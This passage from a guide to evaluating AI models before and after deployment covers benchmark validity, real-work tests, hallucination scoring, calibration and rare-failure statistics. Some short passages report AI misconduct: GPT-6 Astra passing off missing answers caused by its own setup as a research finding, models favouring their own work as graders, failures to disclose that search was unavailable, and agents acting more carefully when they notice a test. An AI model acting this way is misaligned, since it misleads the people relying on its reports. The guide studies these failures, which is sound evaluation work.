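A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows that a gap between test results and performance in use can exist from the start and that another can open later. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplied the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had no part in building it. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's documents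 had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

At the hospital's alert level, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of stays. About 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, so the model would catch about 22 of those cases, miss 44, and send about 160 false alerts. Part of the gap may come from the definition of sepsis, since Epic used billing codes and the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

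Any hospital could have found this out by running the model on old records before switching it on. But old records couldn't have revealed the problem that led the University of Michigan's hospital to turn the model off in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the model was sending too many false alerts.

Ordinary events can also cause drift after release. Users who find that a tool handles easy requests start to bring harder ones, and a supplier may update the model without changing its name. A model can also change its own data. If doctors give early treatment to patients whom a model flags for sepsis, fewer of them develop it, and correct alerts start to look like false ones.

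### When the public asks the questions

A randomised trial led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 provides the clearest evidence on how much users matter. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. They had to decide what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

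When the chatbots were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and they sometimes missed the right suggestion when the chatbot made one.

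The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A medical exam can't test this because its questions already include all the details needed to answer them.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 deployments (25 by another count in the paper) in education, health care, software and law where good scores did not lead to good results. The sepsis model is one of them. They blame three habits among evaluators. The first is using a convenient measure in place of what they care about, as when an algorithm used what patients cost an insurer to measure how ill they were. The second is measuring how people perform with the tool but not what they can still do without it. The third is reporting averages that hide failures for particular groups or places.

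Mondal and Bhardwaj set out to collect failures, so their examples don't show how common failure is. Some of their figures also need context. For example, they cite security flaws in nearly 40% of programs written by a coding assistant, but that figure comes from tasks chosen because such flaws were likely.

Their proposed remedy is to measure what they call utility:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

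*C* is a set of measures of what a person can do, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they remember. The result depends on what counts as "before", and an assistant could do well on one comparison and badly on another. The software firm could compare an engineer's performance today with and without the assistant, which shows how much it helps in the moment. Or it could test the engineer without the assistant now and again in six months to see whether their own skills had declined.

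### Benchmark scores and real work

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks showed that few come with evidence that would let a buyer skip all this. Even good construct validity may not be enough. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, distinguishes construct validity from criterion validity, which is whether a score agrees with a known standard or predicts real-world results. A coding benchmark could contain only real programming tasks and still be a poor guide to which model's work the firm's engineers would accept.

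The Remote Labor Index gets closer to real work by using projects that freelancers completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, when models were already doing very well on many academic tests. The projects it completed tended to be the cheaper ones, worth $1,720 of roughly $140,000 in total, or 1.2%. Scale AI, which built the index with the center, found that 45.6% of failed submissions were below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% had missing or malformed files.

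By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% in results published by Anthropic, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had scored about 21%. With 240 projects, the standard error on 41.3% is about 3 points, so chance can't explain a rise of this size. Studies of 2025 models are now a poor guide to what the best models can do.

Whether a 41.3% success rate is useful depends on how quickly someone can check the work. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours and checking the AI's version takes one, and the professional has to start again if the AI's version is bad. At a 2.5% success rate, trying the AI first takes 10.75 hours on average, which is longer than doing the project without it. At 41.3%, it takes about 6.9 hours. The AI saves time once its success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the working time, here 10%.

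Epoch AI has similarly tested models on its own work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do, trying AI on them, and repeating this as models improve. By October 2026 the project had grown to six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet.

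That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models. The work probably met many of the other requirements, but a reader who trusted the write-up would have been worse off than with no experiment. But Epoch AI had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step, and an average across tasks would have hidden that the model could usually do it.

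Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 attempt the task from a 2016 statistics competition 20 times, using the same instructions as the human teams. Each team had to write one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 unseen datasets. Three of the model's 20 programs didn't run, and five others gave wildly wrong estimates. Eight were about as accurate as the middling human entries, and none matched the best.

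By contrast, ChatGPT 5.2 had equalled or beaten professionals 74.9% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of office tasks. Both results can be right, because GDPval averages over many tasks and Perrett and colleagues repeated a single hard one. Two of the programs were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations, which anyone would notice. The program that was off by about three is more worrying, because a busy analyst might believe it. Newer models may do much better, but an average score over many tasks would still not show how much the results vary on one of them.

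### Whether rankings carry over

A buyer might reply that the exact score doesn't matter as long as the model that does better on the test also does better at work. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the best case for this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that scores don't carry over even to similar datasets. But the order of the models often does, and Hardt considers rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

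Image recognition supports this. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original method as closely as they could, and tried dozens of existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Most of the drop disappeared when the researchers used images whose labels more people had agreed on, so the new images seem to have been slightly harder. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models again ranked in the same order.

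*SHELF* (2026) found a similar result outside image recognition. It ranked embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings, on how well they sorted library records by subject. In a first round, the ranking on synthetic records had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking on one real collection and 0.78 with another. The agreement was still clear when the researchers extended the comparison to 24 models. This level of agreement is good enough for discarding weak candidates, but not for choosing between the top two.

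Hardt doesn't extend the argument to today's language models. In the ImageNet era, every model learned from the same training images, but developers now train on whatever they choose, so some models have been trained more for a given test than others. General benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which can be fragile. Hardt says that adding weak models to some popular benchmarks can change the order of the strongest ones. According to Quanta Magazine's October 2026 summary of Hardt's view, benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed.

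Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had compared old and new models after training them equally on a task. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether this step also makes rankings on different benchmarks agree. Without it, rankings on one benchmark were a poor guide to rankings on another, even when both were meant to measure similar skills. After equal training, the rankings agreed well, and a single number per model explained nearly all the scores. This is probably the right comparison for a firm that plans to train a model on its own data anyway. But a firm that will use a model as sold needs to know how well prepared each model already is, and equal training removes those differences.

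Epoch AI's results are a harder test of the argument. Its Capabilities Index reduces each model to one number, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The method can compare models that never took the same tests, but it assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say isn't true. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on software tasks and worse on a test that involved images, while Google's models did the reverse.

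*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported a new round of hand grading at Epoch AI. The two models roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch AI's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

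This doesn't strictly refute Hardt, because a tie doesn't predict which model will do better. But a buyer who took the tie to mean the models were interchangeable would have been badly wrong about this job. The 17-point gap is also less certain than it looks. If the November round had about 11 tasks, like October's, the gap would pass the usual significance test only if the standard deviation of the per-task differences between the models was below about 25 points.

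Which of the two models is better at "real work" seems to depend on the tasks, since another set puts them in a different order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but call it bad at software engineering. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis built this benchmark around the fields where it expects the best models to be worth most, so the tasks are very different from the daily work of a research group.

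The same thing happened with the previous pair. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1's overall score at 166 in October, so a two-point difference on this index means little.

The firm can still use rankings to make a shortlist. A model that does far worse on several coding benchmarks is unlikely to be the best at the firm's code. To choose between models with similar scores, the firm should ignore the overall index and run its own test.

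### Testing on the job itself

The firm should first draw a random sample of cases from its own recent work, perhaps 300, including the dull ones and those that people gave up on. Managers who pick the cases themselves will tend to pick memorable ones. The firm should write down what counts as acceptable work before anyone sees the models' answers, and people should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Hong found that the models preferred their own work to better work by humans, so a candidate model should not grade itself. Graders should record invented facts separately from other errors.

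Next, the firm should split the results by date and by user group. If a model does much better on old cases than on new ones, the old answers may have leaked into its training data, or the work may have changed. Group averages matter because a small group barely affects the overall score. If 5% of users get right answers only half the time and everyone else gets them 90% of the time, the overall score is still 88%. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 cases from that small group. Even if the model got all 15 right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would start at about 80%. The firm would do better to draw extra cases from small groups and then reweight the results when calculating the overall score.

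The firm also has to test the whole product with the people who will use it. The test can be small. The two speakers of Arabic and Nepali found serious faults in the emergency translation system during one visit, using phrases from real text messages. For a bigger decision, the firm can randomly assign tasks to engineers with and without the model, then compare the time taken and the share of work that passes review.

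A model should be compared with what people do now. Court and colleagues note that people often compare machine translation with no translation at all, but this call centre already had human interpreters for voice calls and used them about 4,000 times in 2024. A text service could still help someone who can't safely speak, but its value shouldn't be judged as if the call centre had no interpreters.

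Before anyone relies on the model, the firm can run it silently, storing its answers to live requests without showing them to staff. A hospital could have run the sepsis model this way for a few months and counted how many alerts were right, without sending nurses any false ones. A silent run catches strange inputs and broken connections that a prepared sample misses. However, it can't show how people will react to the answers, which was the main problem in the Oxford trial, so the firm also needs the test with users. The firm may then want to release the model in stages.

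After release, some warning signs appear quickly. The firm can track the mix of requests, the share that fit no known type, and how often staff rewrite or reject the model's work. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. Staff may reject less work because the model has improved, or because they have stopped checking.

Someone has to keep grading a random sample to measure accuracy. Suppose the model was right 88% of the time at release, and the firm grades 200 cases a month and investigates whenever 34 or more are wrong. If accuracy hasn't changed, the firm has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If accuracy drops to 83%, the firm has a 53% chance of noticing in any one month and a 78% chance within two months. A firm that needs to catch the drop sooner should grade more cases. It should also keep the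 original 300 cases private and run them again whenever the supplier updates the model, because an update can suddenly change the results even if the work stays the same.

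## Measuring hallucination before release

Users notice when a program crashes, but they can't tell an invented date from a real one just by reading it, so the firm's graders should record invented facts separately from other errors. How often a model invents facts depends heavily on what the test asks, what sources the model can consult, and whether it is penalized for admitting ignorance.

### What the model can get wrong

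A model can get facts about the world wrong, such as the year of a battle. Evaluators usually measure this with a closed-book test, in which the model answers factual questions without searching or consulting any documents.

A model can also add claims that a supplied document doesn't support. To test for this, evaluators give the model a document, ask for a summary or an answer, and compare each statement with the text. The test doesn't check whether the statements are true. If a model summarises a contract and adds the court's correct address, the addition fails because the contract doesn't contain it, but a faithful summary of a false news story passes.

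Invented sources need another test. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles and years, all wrong. An evaluator can catch this by looking up every reference a model gives, then checking that each real one supports the claim. The second check takes longer, but it is worth doing because a lawyer, for example, may find it harder to notice that a real case doesn't support the claim than that a case doesn't exist.

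### Why models get rare facts wrong

The same paper gives the best-known explanation of why models invent facts. It first proves that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to errors even if every sentence in the training data is true.

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible statement. Anyone could therefore use it as a judge, accepting a statement as true if its probability is above some cutoff. Kalai and colleagues imagine giving this judge an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. If the judge often gets them wrong, the model must also produce false statements when it writes:

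$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_judge is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false replies to a question. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining normally keeps it small.

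Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose a fifth of the questions are about people whose birthdays the model has never read. For those people, the judge can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It can reject every date and get all the true statements wrong, or accept every date and get all the false ones wrong. Either way, it fails on half of that fifth, or 10% of the mixture. Doubling this gives 20%. Subtracting 2/364, or about half a point, for the two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") leaves about 19.5%. The model will therefore state a wrong birthday at least that often, less δ.

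A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate what share of facts is missing from a model's training data, even though nobody can list them all. If 20 of the first 100 birds a birdwatcher sees belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this minimum, where *N* is the number of training examples. The correction is 12 percentage points for a million examples but only 1.5 for 100 million, so the simple version works only with a lot of data. Models are likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only in a single obituary, but they seldom get Einstein's wrong, since it appears in so many places.

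Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better models can remove this kind of error, but reasoning cannot supply a birthday missing from the training data. Models also repeat falsehoods that appear in that data.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version lets the evaluator decide which statements are errors, but it still assumes error-free training text. Its 20% figure also applies to a model straight after pretraining, whereas the products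 people buy have had further training.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Developers could use that further training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage them from doing so. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, "I don't know" always scores zero, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

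Their alternative is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula makes it 3.)

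Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 35.

| Threshold | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 60 | 55 |
| 50% | 1 point | 20 | 45 |
| 75% | 3 points | −60 | 25 |
| 90% | 9 points | −300 | −35 |

A has higher ordinary accuracy, but B scores higher when the penalty for an error is more than a sixth of a point. If B is simply A with the ability to abstain, this is because A got 5 right and 30 wrong on the 35 questions that B skipped. At a threshold of 90%, even B scores lower than a program that never answers.

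These answers predate the new scoring rules, and a model told about the penalty might have abstained more. Kalai and colleagues therefore want every question to state the threshold. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious to make a model, and a model that suits one penalty will not suit another. They also want the rule added to mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test does little if most of the scores developers compete on still reward guessing.

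### Measuring calibration

The threshold rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, just as it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

To measure calibration, an evaluator asks for a confidence level with each answer, groups the answers by confidence, and compares each group with its actual accuracy. Suppose a model answers 500 questions:

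| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 100 | 50% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here *b* is a confidence group and *n_b* is the number of answers in it. The example gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points. This average doesn't show the most useful result, that answers given with 75% confidence are right only 60% of the time. With 200 answers in that group, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the 15-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The five-point gap in the smallest group could easily be chance.

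Asking a model for percentages isn't always practical, and it may state one confidence level and act on another. Kalai and colleagues suggest running the same questions with several confidence thresholds in the instructions. At a 90% threshold, more than 90% of the answers the model gives should be right. If far fewer are, the model is overconfident. If it abstains on questions that it nearly always gets right at lower thresholds, it is too cautious.

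Good calibration doesn't prevent hallucination by itself. A model with no information about a person's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it assigns equal probability to all 365 dates, but if it has to name one, it will almost certainly be wrong. Further training can also make calibration worse. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

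### Closed-book results in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The test uses the one-point penalty above, so the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported at its release in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

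Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and 79% of answers right, so about 12% were wrong. The table shows the same calculation for two earlier models. Rounding could change the percentage of wrong answers by about a point.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
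|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the last row may understate the progress. Leaked questions don't seem to be a serious problem, since scores on the published and unpublished questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

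GPT-5.5 is a real example of model A. In the spring results from Artificial Analysis, it had the highest accuracy of any model but came third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. When Fable 5.2 fails to give a right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time instead of abstaining or answering in part. The 57% is not the share of all its answers that are false. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0%, so this rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

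A buyer's choice between Gemini and Claude could depend on how serious an error would be. Both Gemini models have net scores below the top three, so they can't have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Suppose one of them got 60% right. At a 4% hallucination rate, it would have got only 1.6% of all the questions wrong. Fable 5.2 would outscore it by 67 to about 58 if each wrong answer lost one point, but would trail it by 43 to about 55 if each lost three.

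### With documents and with search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, tested the same models closed-book, with supplied documents and with a search tool. The models are a year old and no longer the best available, but the results show how much scores depend on the kind of test. The figures are percentages of accurate answers, each with a margin of error of about two points.

| | Closed-book | Supplied documents | Search |
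|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 |

GPT-5 scored 14 points higher when given documents than on the closed-book test, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 7 points lower. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor by 13 points on the closed-book test but trailed it by 5 points with documents, a gap too large to be chance. A firm that wants a model to summarise contracts could therefore have ended up with a worse one by upgrading.

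The tests use different questions, so the differences between columns don't show how much documents or search help. Measuring that requires asking the same questions with search on and off. Kalai and colleagues cite studies finding that search generally reduces hallucination, but they warn that it isn't a cure-all. When a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess, and search doesn't help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word. The legal research tools that hallucinated on more than 17% of queries also retrieved documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at the search company Vectara and three universities, reports that models given documents still frequently contradict them or add unsupported claims.

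An evaluator should also test what happens when the search tool fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model is given a task that would normally need search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test checks whether the model discloses this in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it about ten times as often as Astra. Disclosure matters because users are more likely to trust an answer if they think the model looked it up.

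### Why there is no single hallucination rate

Astra's published rates differ even more. OpenAI's launch page gave 4.2%, while the closed-book test from Artificial Analysis gave 51%. The 51% is a share of the questions that Astra didn't answer correctly. Combined with Astra's best net score of 44, it suggests that Astra gave wrong answers to about 19% of all questions. OpenAI has barely described the internal test behind the 4.2%, so outsiders can't easily tell what that figure covers.

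When OpenAI briefly changed that figure to 2%, Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Astra's listed rate was therefore about a third of Sol's in one version of the page and about a fifth in another.

When answers are long, an evaluator also has to choose whether to count false statements or answers that contain at least one. Suppose a model writes biographies with 20 statements each, and each statement has an independent 2% chance of being false. Its hallucination rate is 2% per statement but 33% per biography, and a company could truthfully advertise either figure.

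A bare hallucination rate therefore means little without the questions, the tools and the method of counting behind it.

### When the grader is wrong

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so evaluators often use another model to grade them. Vectara's original leaderboard uses a detector called HHEM. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, HHEM gives each text a score from 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (consistent with the source), and Vectara recommends a cutoff of 0.5. A different cutoff would give a different hallucination rate for the same summaries.

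Grader errors matter most when hallucinations are uncommon. Suppose 3% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, and the grader catches 80% of these but flags 5% of the sound summaries. The reported rate will be 0.03 × 80 + 0.97 × 5 = 7.3%, and two-thirds of the flags will be false alarms. A second model that hallucinates twice as often, in 6% of its summaries, will get a reported rate of 9.5%, which is only about 30% higher.

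An evaluator who knows how often the grader errs can correct for it:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

For the first model, this gives (7.25 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 3%. But people have to estimate the grader's error rates by checking a sample by hand. If they estimate the 5% from 200 sound summaries, that alone adds a standard error of about 2 points to the corrected 3%. For low rates, it may be better for people to check every summary the grader flags and a random sample of the rest.

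Vectara's researchers built FaithJudge, a language-model grader that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations, because of the limits of existing detectors. They report that it is substantially better than those detectors. Vectara has also introduced a harder leaderboard based on articles it doesn't publish.

### Objections to rewarding abstention

Some people object that a model that often says "I don't know" is less useful, and model B does give five fewer right answers than model A. Someone looking for a half-remembered film title may prefer a guess, because checking it takes seconds. A low *t* in the threshold rule suits this user, but the rule treats all errors alike and ignores useful replies that fall between a confident answer and none. "Sometime in autumn" is a better reply than a wrong date or "I don't know", and a test with only three categories may not give it proper credit.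 Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that three categories are still better than two.

Developers are still adjusting how often their models abstain. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, so it gives more right answers and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower. Whether that makes it a worse model depends on whether one point is the right penalty for an error.

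Kalai and colleagues dispute the argument that hallucination is inevitable and that better scoring therefore can't remove it. A system with a database of answers and a calculator, they note, would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to every question those two couldn't answer. But such a system would be of little use as a general assistant. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

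A penalty can also only discourage answers in which the model has low confidence. A model that has learned a common misconception and has 95% confidence in it will still answer at a threshold of 90%. The paper's argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper includes no experiment showing that changing the main benchmarks would make models hallucinate less.

The AA-Omniscience results suggest that much of the recent progress came from models knowing more facts rather than abstaining more. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, right answers rose by 12 points and wrong ones fell by 12, while the share of partial answers and abstentions stayed at about 9%. This comparison is imperfect because the questions changed. The two Gemini 4 models show that a developer can also reduce wrong answers by making a model abstain. Scoring that penalises errors rewards both improvements, so it is worth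 using even if it can't eliminate hallucination.

### Choosing the questions

The rare-fact theory predicts that a model will hallucinate more on unfamiliar subjects, where more of the facts appear once in its training data or not at all. Suppose a model is wrong on 3% of questions about famous court cases and 25% of questions about obscure local rulings. On a test with 80% famous cases and 20% local rulings, its error rate will be 7.4%. At a law firm where those proportions are reversed, it will be 20.6%. This is domain drift again, and it's easy to miss because a test labelled "law" seems to match the firm's work.

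The best model can also vary by subject. In its spring results, Artificial Analysis found that models from three companies led in the six fields, and it recommended choosing a model for the intended use instead of by its overall score.

An evaluator should take questions from real requests and keep the obscure names, recent events and local details that make them difficult. Some questions should have no answer, such as one about a clause that the supplied contract doesn't contain, to test whether the model abstains when it should. The model should have the same documents and search tool as the finished product. Graders should record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that the firm can later change the penalty for wrong answers without repeating the test.

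The penalty for an error should also depend on the job. Suppose a right answer saves a lawyer 10 minutes, an error takes 90 minutes to find and fix, and an abstention neither saves nor wastes time. An error then wastes nine times as much time as a right answer saves, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%. If the lawyer checks every answer anyway and an error wastes only 10 minutes, a threshold of 50% is enough.

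If a model answers 15 of 300 questions wrong, its measured error rate is 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 8%. A test of this size is precise enough to reject a model with a 20% error rate, but much rarer failures need other methods.

Test questions can also come from complaints about an earlier model, but these are better for comparing models than for estimating the error rate. OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in normal use because it picked conversations where hallucination was likely. This selection can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. If all the flagged errors came from one older model, an equally good replacement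 would probably make fewer errors on those conversations because it would fail on different ones. A fair comparison also needs a random sample of requests.

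## Rare failures and models that notice tests

Suppose the software firm runs its coding agent on 1,000 tasks from its own work, and the agent never deletes a file it should have kept. A failure too rare to show up in 1,000 tasks can still happen many times in a year of heavy use. The agent may also have behaved more carefully than usual because it recognised that it was being tested.

### What a clean run leaves open

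If the agent has a probability *p* of a wrongful deletion on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm wants to know the highest failure rate that its clean run doesn't rule out. By the usual 95% standard, this is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

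The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 1,000 clean tasks, the limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 deletions in a million tasks. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tasks can't show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tasks.

Real tests often support an even weaker conclusion. If the firm ran 100 different tasks ten times each, and deletions depend entirely on the task, it has only 100 independent trials, so the limit is 3%. If its checks detect only half of wrongful deletions, the limit doubles. The rule also assumes that the test tasks match the mix of tasks the agent will do later.

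A single deletion during the test would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The firm might then change the agent's instructions and rerun the same 1,000 tasks until none results in a deletion. That would show that the firm had fixed the failure it knew about, but it would need new tasks to use the rule of three again.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Common failures also add up when a job needs many successes. An agent that succeeds at each task 95% of the time completes ten independent tasks without a failure only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Evaluators write the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed as pass^k.

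| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 11% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 60% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The middle column suits a job where results are easy to check, such as searching for a proof that a computer can verify. The firm needs the last column for an agent that works unattended.

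The table assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't. A model that always solves the same 95% of tasks would get a randomly chosen task right ten times in a row 95% of the time, rather than 60%. An evaluator therefore has to run each task several times. If a model gets a task right in 5 of 6 runs, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failure. Its estimated pass^4 on that task (the chance that all four attempts succeed) is 33%, while its pass@4 (the chance that at least one succeeds) is 100%.

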